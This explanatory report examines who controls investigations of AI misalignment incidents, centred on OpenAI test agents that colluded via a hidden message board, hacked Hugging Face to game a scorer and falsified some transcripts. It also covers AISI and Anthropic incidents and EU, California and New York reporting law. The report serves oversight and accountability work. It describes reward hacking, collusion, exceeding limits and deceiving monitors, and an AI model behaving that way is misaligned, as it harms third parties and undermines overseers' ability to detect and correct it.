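# Who Decides What Is Published About AI Incidents: Outside Investigators and Developers' Obligations

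## What an incident investigation is and who holds the evidence

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into what an AI system did, and why, after it caused or nearly caused harm. The hardest cases are misalignment incidents, in which an AI system knowingly acts against the intentions of its developer or user, with real or potential harm. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds the records of what it did. In a well-documented example from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

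OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and helped one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no solution, and they went into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of this raised their scores, because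 most of them already had the right answer by cheating and the extra check they were trying to get past did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

### The investigators

An outside investigator is a person or body, not on the developer's payroll, that examines an incident and reports on it. In this case, the investigator was a team of two people from METR and one from Redwood Research who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices.

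METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of their models, which it values at roughly $400,000 for the Hugging Face work. This mattered because three people could not have gone through the records in the time they had without AI help.

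Redwood Research, which is less well known to the general public, is a nonprofit that works on "AI control", meaning ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its developer. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's competitors, among the companies Redwood advises. Its funding is less well documented than METR's. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Redwood had received over $9.4 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as of July 2022.

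The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a publicly funded research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before their release. The companies provide these models under voluntary agreements, the Shepparton News reports. AISI also had its own incident that July. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

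AISI was therefore the tester, the owner of the machines and the investigator. It intends to have METR carry out an independent review. AISI is one of METR's donors, so that review has a funding tie that the OpenAI investigation did not have. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

### What evidence exists, and where it sits

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the useful evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. They note that public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because contributions are voluntary and the most useful items are sensitive. They want developers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

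The central record of a misalignment incident is the transcript, which covers one agent's run and includes its actions and, where available, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers). Other evidence includes server logs, the data and records from the model's training, the model itself, and what staff remember.

| Kind of evidence | Developer | Victim | Testing firm or public authority |
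|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and chains of thought | Those of its own runs | None | Those of tests it ran itself |
| Server logs | Its own network | Its own servers, including files the agents left there | Its own test machines |
| Training data and records | All of them | None | None |
| The model | Full control | None | Use of it, if the developer agrees |
| Staff memory | Researchers and security staff | Security staff | Testers |

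The victim of an incident may hold little of the evidence, as the Hugging Face case shows. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and worked out that an autonomous AI agent was behind it, but could not tell whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and published its disclosure five days before OpenAI came forward. Even the 23-page account that Hugging Face published later in July had input from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

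Training records are the most closely held evidence. After the incident, OpenAI used its monitoring tools to review a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, an internal research model never meant for release. It found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. That is probably the most useful finding for anyone trying to prevent a repeat, and no outsider could have made it. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the training origins of the behaviour.

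METR could not access the model either. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents investigators from rerunning the same situation with one detail changed, which is how they would normally test an explanation.

Server logs can show that something happened, but investigators need staff's recollections to establish who knew about it and what they made of it. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and several of them said that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that one of its teams saw such activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance.

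The AI system under investigation may also have altered the records, a difficulty peculiar to this field. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All those it found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign of anything more ambitious, but it could not rule that out. An investigator may therefore have to doubt the records even when the developer has handed them over in good faith.

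### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

An investigation's independence depends on who makes at least four decisions: what to investigate, what to conclude, what to release, and when to release it. Different parties can make these decisions, as they did in the Hugging Face case, although people tend to treat independence as a single property.

OpenAI largely decided what to investigate. It set the dates and agreed with the investigators, METR and Redwood, on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which it had requested. The investigators kept editorial control, meaning power over the report's conclusions and wording. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and adjusted emphasis and tone in response, but they stand by their substantive claims. However, they say they were conscious that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting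 investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls.

OpenAI could require redactions (removals of information before publication), so it decided whether anything not already public was released, apart from a general description of the terms. In practice, OpenAI and the investigators shared the decision about timing. Both published on August 26, and the investigators could hardly have published before OpenAI had finished redacting.

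It matters which of these a developer holds, because a report can be sound in every conclusion and still leave out what many readers most want to know. On publication day, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. That information came from OpenAI's own technical report. METR's silence on the matter did not imply approval, because OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were both outside the scope, meaning the dates, events and questions that an investigation may cover.

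When a developer reports on its own incident, it makes all four decisions itself. The same is true of AISI's account of its July incident, at least until METR finishes its review. Readers therefore have less information for judging what these accounts leave out. This does not make either account false, and OpenAI's includes a good deal that is unflattering to OpenAI.

### Why the bare event is not enough

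By July 21 the public knew that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the open questions: how hard it was to get out of the test environment, what instructions the agents had received, how much these models differed from the ones customers use, whether anything similar had happened before, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

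The answers came in August and changed the lesson considerably. The main model was a research model, though METR understood that OpenAI had not built it to misbehave or to comply with every request. Filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off for the test. There had been precursors since May. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI also reported that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on this test. If that is right, the agents could have been caught, and the main failure was that nobody was watching this test. The claim rests on OpenAI's word, because checking it was not part of METR's job.

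The most important practical question is whether an agent was confused or knew that it was breaking its limits. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make the system run faster, which the essay calls a mistake, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, which the essay calls misalignment, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs a stronger and more expensive safeguard.

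Telling them apart takes work, and alarming behaviour often has a mundane explanation. The essay collects ten cases. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The essay's own study gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking a small coding job that was blocked by many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the errors against instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and when asked in the third person what someone should do, it never recommended leaving them, so it had not misunderstood the job. In a second test, the model chose between a narrow review of its work and a broad one that would expose the bypass. It did not favour the narrow review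 after cheating. The essay concludes that the model was lazy, reports no substantial evidence of misalignment, and warns that the second test could have missed something.

That method depends on running the model again, which METR could not do with the main model, so it had to judge the agents' intent mostly from what they wrote. One agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR found no agent that had concluded the hack was a legitimate part of the task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The check on whether agents understood they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and AI tools did most of the reading, but METR's concern was that these tools tended to be too charitable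 to the agents.

On this evidence, the attack counts as misalignment, but the agents were also confused. They were wrong about the scorer, and some treated a "GO" from another agent as real authorisation. Clearer task instructions would probably have done little, since the instructions already restricted agents to the specified flaw. OpenAI is addressing the confusion by training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust orders from unknown parties. Preventing what agents do knowingly requires isolation and monitoring that still work when an agent looks for a way round them.

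AISI's incident is harder to classify. The institute could not be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and a faulty prompt had led some to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. But one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. AISI responded by tightening network controls and adding live monitoring, on the principle that containment should not depend on what a model chooses to do. These measures help whichever explanation is right, but someone still has to find out why the model acted as it did to judge whether it is safe to use where controls are looser.

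## What developers must report by law, and to whom

The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. As of December 2026, none of these laws requires a developer to open its records to METR or any other private investigator. The United States has no federal standard for reporting AI incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The safety accord that several of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

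An incident report to an authority is a notice that the law requires a developer to send to a government body. Under these laws, the report generally stays confidential.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | Same as California |
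| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Department of Financial Services |
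| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What the public sees | Nothing by right | Yearly anonymised totals, starting in 2027 | No individual reports by right; the department reports yearly to the governor and legislature |

### The European duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. These are broadly the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The companies must report relevant information about the incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not set a deadline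 in days.

The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers can voluntarily sign and follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. After learning that its model played a part in an incident, a signatory has two days to send a first report if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

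A developer facing an ambiguous event has an incentive to argue that it falls below the reporting threshold. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to weaken that incentive. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also notes that the Code mentions near misses in three places, while the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to revise their safety documents, but it is unclear whether they must report them. An outside investigator negotiating with a signatory can therefore expect it to have some internal record of near misses, and should ask for it.

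Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) is the source for the fines. It also quotes an industry executive who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI already had a duty to report, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so.

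### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance, so the AI Office does not have to rely on what developers choose to report. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first such requests to August 29, 2026. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Lawyers were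 then disputing how far the Act reaches.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

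This is the closest any of the three laws comes to giving an outsider a right of access. The experts must be independent of AI companies, and they may come from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Someone from METR might well qualify. But an appointed expert works for the Commission, which decides what to examine and controls what is published, and Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. No developer could veto the expert's access, but the expert would not have the freedom to publish that METR negotiated with OpenAI.

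Article 92 is also not well suited to investigating a misalignment incident. It concerns the model itself, but the most important evidence in the Hugging Face case was in transcripts, server logs and staff's memories. The Commission could request transcripts and logs under Article 91 if it needed them to check compliance. Neither article expressly provides for interviewing employees, as METR did.

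### California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
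- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if the model threatens to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

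SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach transcripts or logs, and may choose whether to amend the report later. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, describes these weaknesses in its analysis of European law, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

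SB 53 has a second reporting requirement that could matter more for misalignment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Hugging Face attack came from internal use, so early warnings might appear in these summaries. But the requirement covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, and as LawAI observes, a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

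The penalty for breaking SB 53 is small compared with the EU's. According to O'Melveny, another law firm, the California Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these same large developers. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million.

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition of an incident and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also requires the same four pieces of information. The main difference in incident reporting is that developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services will also be able to make rules under the Act, a power that California's emergency office mostly lacks.

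California may soon change its definition of a critical safety incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that an order Governor Gavin Newsom issued on September 18 directs state agencies to recommend a definition that would cover losses of control like the one at OpenAI. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the four existing categories stand until the Legislature changes them. LawAI wants the new categories to be based on observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would then not have to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased", which would also make it harder for them to conclude that it has not.

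### The Hugging Face incident under each law

Three of the four categories in California's SB 53 are easy to rule out. No one stole the model's weights, no one was injured, and the theft of a limited amount of private data caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but under the law that counts only if it causes death or injury.

It is harder to decide whether the incident falls under SB 53's deception category. The falsified transcript entries that METR found look like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, even if they were only small tests. The law's exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exception more broadly, as excluding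 the incident because it happened during a safety evaluation.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the models met SB 53's definition of a frontier model. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible had crossed the computing threshold. The second is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A developer could argue that a few clumsy edits to a log do not demonstrate such a risk. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents had just attacked another company together, and that some were experimenting with falsifying the records their developer would use to catch them.

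The state has taken the view that favors developers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their accounts, so the evidence of falsified transcripts was not yet public. His conclusion is probably still the safer reading of the statute, but that evidence was reason to look more closely at the deception category.

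Under New York's law, the same doubt would have arisen, with less time to resolve it. If the law had been in force and the incident had qualified, a 72-hour reporting deadline counted from OpenAI's own alarm on July 19 would have fallen on July 22, a day after the company publicly disclosed the incident.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by four outcomes: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products built for some use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the models inside those products. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it does not clarify how the definition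 applies to models.

Of the four outcomes, LawAI finds only harm to property plausible. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. But "property" in this definition appears to mean physical things, which the agents did not damage, so the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

The Commission reads its own law more broadly. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, giving as examples cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that this wording can also cover attacks by a model, rather than only attacks on one, because a model that exfiltrates itself is the one acting. It also cites the Code of Practice,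 which requires a report if the involvement of a signatory's model "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

The second argument is more persuasive than the first because self-exfiltration still concerns the model's own weights, while reporting under the Code depends on what the model's involvement led to. Because the Code is voluntary, the case for a duty to report is strong for a signatory such as OpenAI and weaker for a developer that never signed. No court has settled the question.

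It is also uncertain whether the Act applied, because it essentially covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was internal. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too, since omitting the main model would omit the most relevant information. If only the internal model had taken part, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

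The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. OpenAI would therefore have done so by July 21, two days after its alarm, which is within the Code's five-day limit if the limit runs from the alarm. This briefing may not have been the written report that the Code requires. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software registry RubyGems, as Euractiv confirmed with the Commission in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, so one disclosure does not show that the duty works reliably.

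### Subpoenas, attorney general demands and discovery

American authorities can obtain far more than an incident report contains by issuing a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents or give testimony. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI around the start of October, as part of an inquiry that began with Hugging Face and now covers other cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta could issue it whether or not SB 53 applied, because his office has general powers to investigate possible violations of state law.

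Such a demand can cover transcripts, training records, internal messages and executives' testimony, including evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew and when, a question METR had agreed not to examine. The recipient can object that a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome. It can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which may include records of a company's internal inquiry if lawyers ran it.

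The Federal Trade Commission, which can issue its own compulsory demands, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Attorneys general from 15 states are seeking information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress have also demanded records, with little result, according to Mission Local. Letters from individual members have no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

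METR is a private organisation and has none of these powers. In the United States, a private party can compel evidence mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. To reach that stage, METR would need a legal claim and an injury of its own, and studying an incident provides neither. The new AI laws do not provide a claim either, because the RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits and SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

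Hugging Face is much better placed to sue, since the agents broke into its servers. It might do so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI finds it plausible that the law applies to AI agents but warns that courts would have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. Hugging Face may also be reluctant to sue because Nvidia, which supplies chips to OpenAI, agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion.

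In Europe, the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, including incident reporting, according to Help Net Security, so a nonprofit cannot use it to complain about how a provider reports incidents. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and people with a professional connection to the provider can use a whistleblower tool.

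California's newest laws also do not require a developer to admit an auditor after an incident. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two bills that Newsom signed on September 9. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Both regulate who may audit a company's compliance with state law.

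A nonprofit can still take part in a compulsory investigation if an authority or a litigant hires it as an expert. It would then see evidence under that party's authority, usually subject to a confidentiality order. An authority can also subpoena an outside investigator's notes and data, and a private confidentiality agreement does not normally defeat a valid subpoena. Anyone who signs an access agreement with a developer should settle in advance what happens if a subpoena arrives.

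### How a developer can comply while the public learns nothing

Suppose a model deceives its developer in a way that the developer clearly must report under SB 53. The developer files its short report on the fifteenth day through the state's confidential portal. A journalist who asks for a copy will not get one, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state may share the report with the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. Even legislators may receive a version that omits whatever the company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025).

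From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information and must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. Even if developers fully met their duty to report, the public might learn only that they reported three incidents in a year, and not which companies or models were involved.

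A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of the evidence in a misalignment incident can fit that description, including training methods, the design of internal tests and perhaps the transcripts. Trade-secret law gives a developer grounds to object when someone else wants to publish its information, but does not stop the developer from publishing that information itself, as OpenAI did in August.

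Compulsory investigations have similar limits. California law generally forbids officers from disclosing confidential business information obtained by investigative subpoena, except in settings such as court testimony. In a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that keeps trade secrets from the public. Evidence may become public through a trial, a settlement or an official's published findings, but this could take years, and it may never happen if the authority closes the case.

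There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report may describe a security flaw that no one has fixed, and companies would probably write less candidly if they expected their reports to become public. However, KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires a developer to tell the public that its AI did the hacking.

Another OpenAI incident shows how little the public can learn about a report to the Commission. Between May 11 and July 2, agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but he declined to say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Without that date, no one outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported "without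 undue delay".

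## Agreeing access and scope with the developer

A private investigator can see a developer's records only with the developer's consent, and the two sides normally agree on the conditions before the investigator sees them. The investigator therefore has to choose which dates and questions to cover without knowing what happened. On July 28, 2026, METR set out the access it thought such work needed. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI that gave it much less access than that.

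### The terms to settle before starting

| Term | What it protects for the investigator | What it protects for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The chance to see how the behaviour began and whether it stopped | Staff time, and unrelated work that appears in the same records |
| Questions | Freedom to follow the evidence to an unwelcome answer | Some certainty about what the report will cover |
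| Data | A record complete enough to support the conclusions | Training methods, customer data and security details |
| Running the model | The means to test an explanation | A dangerous or unreleased model |
| Staff interviews | An account of how the data came about and what people knew | Confidential projects and the company's legal position |
| Payment | Freedom from a financial reason to please the developer | The credibility of a favourable finding |
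| Place of work | Enough time with the evidence | Control over copies |
| Right to publish | The ability to report bad news and explain the limits of the work | Trade secrets and unfixed security flaws |

The ability to run the model is easy to underrate. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had at first taken such statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

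Its researchers then reran the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote.

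In another of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. It continued in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by chance. An investigator with only the original transcript would probably have overestimated how consistently the model stops in this situation.

Investigators also need some say in how the developer searches for data, because the developer may not know what it has. Anthropic had looked for incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

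Staff can explain how someone built a dataset and mention things that nobody logged, but they need permission to speak, so the agreement should lift their confidentiality obligations for interviews. They are likely to speak more freely without their employer present. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

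The right to publish varies widely, even between the same two organisations. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss for dangerous purposes. A nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval for METR's post about the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. They expect different terms in future.

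In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work no matter what else OpenAI redacted. An investigator should insist on at least that right. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a report omits a subject because there was nothing to find or because the developer put it off limits.

### The OpenAI agreement of July 29, 2026

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which METR sets out in its report:

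1. Which models took part in the attack, did OpenAI use them internally or only test them, and were any of them never meant for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What key actions did the agents take, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change during the incident?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
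6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the misaligned behaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions METR had proposed, but OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question was reasonable and its answer informative. ExploitGym's designers estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of the targets through the specified flaw, and METR explains that an impossible task drives agents to look widely for ways to cheat. However, the agreement excluded training, so METR could examine how the test had contributed to the behaviour but not how OpenAI's training had. A reader could easily conclude that the test mattered more. An investigator who accepts an extra question from a developer should check whether it biases the report in this way.

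OpenAI set the investigation period at June 26 to July 13. It told METR that June 26 was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software repository that agents later turned into a message board. It chose July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face's account and METR's transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. In practice the investigation covered less time, since nearly every transcript METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

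The agreement excluded:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- OpenAI's own investigation and the remedies it planned

METR's July proposal had included the first three. The scope also excluded whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, although OpenAI had by then said that credentials on four other platforms were compromised.

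These limits kept METR from following at least one good lead. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training could explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but METR would have had to examine it to find out.

The end date also weakened a finding that was within scope. After July 13, agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by July 19 they had administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran the repository. OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20, so the agents could have altered it first, and METR had no transcripts from those days to check. METR thinks this is unlikely, because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to try, but it cannot rule it out. Anyone negotiating dates should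 ask for everything up to the moment when the developer secured the evidence, even if the incident appears to end sooner.

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and its interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself, but it could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal model that METR could not access. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could use.

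The investigators could study the agents' logs only inside OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report syndicated in The Indian Express. OpenAI first invited them for two days, but they ended up with six, staying until ten at night. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said they understood some of the most important facts, including the complicated way the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day. When investigators can examine evidence only on site, limiting their time there can restrict an investigation as much as limiting the questions they may ask.

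METR took no payment, but OpenAI covered the roughly $400,000 cost of running its models with free API credits. The money was probably less important than OpenAI's cooperation, which METR could not have bought. METR's *Updates* page records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it could have afforded the bill. OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of the models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text). It also gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters that had at first interfered with the analysis. METR calls this second permission crucial. An investigator should settle permissions like these before the first day on site, because every hour lost there matters.

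METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, although Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected one. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting investigators use another company's model. The developer would then have to send its transcripts to a competitor's system, which it might well refuse to do, or find a way to run the other model on its own machines.

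### METR's request and Anthropic's terms

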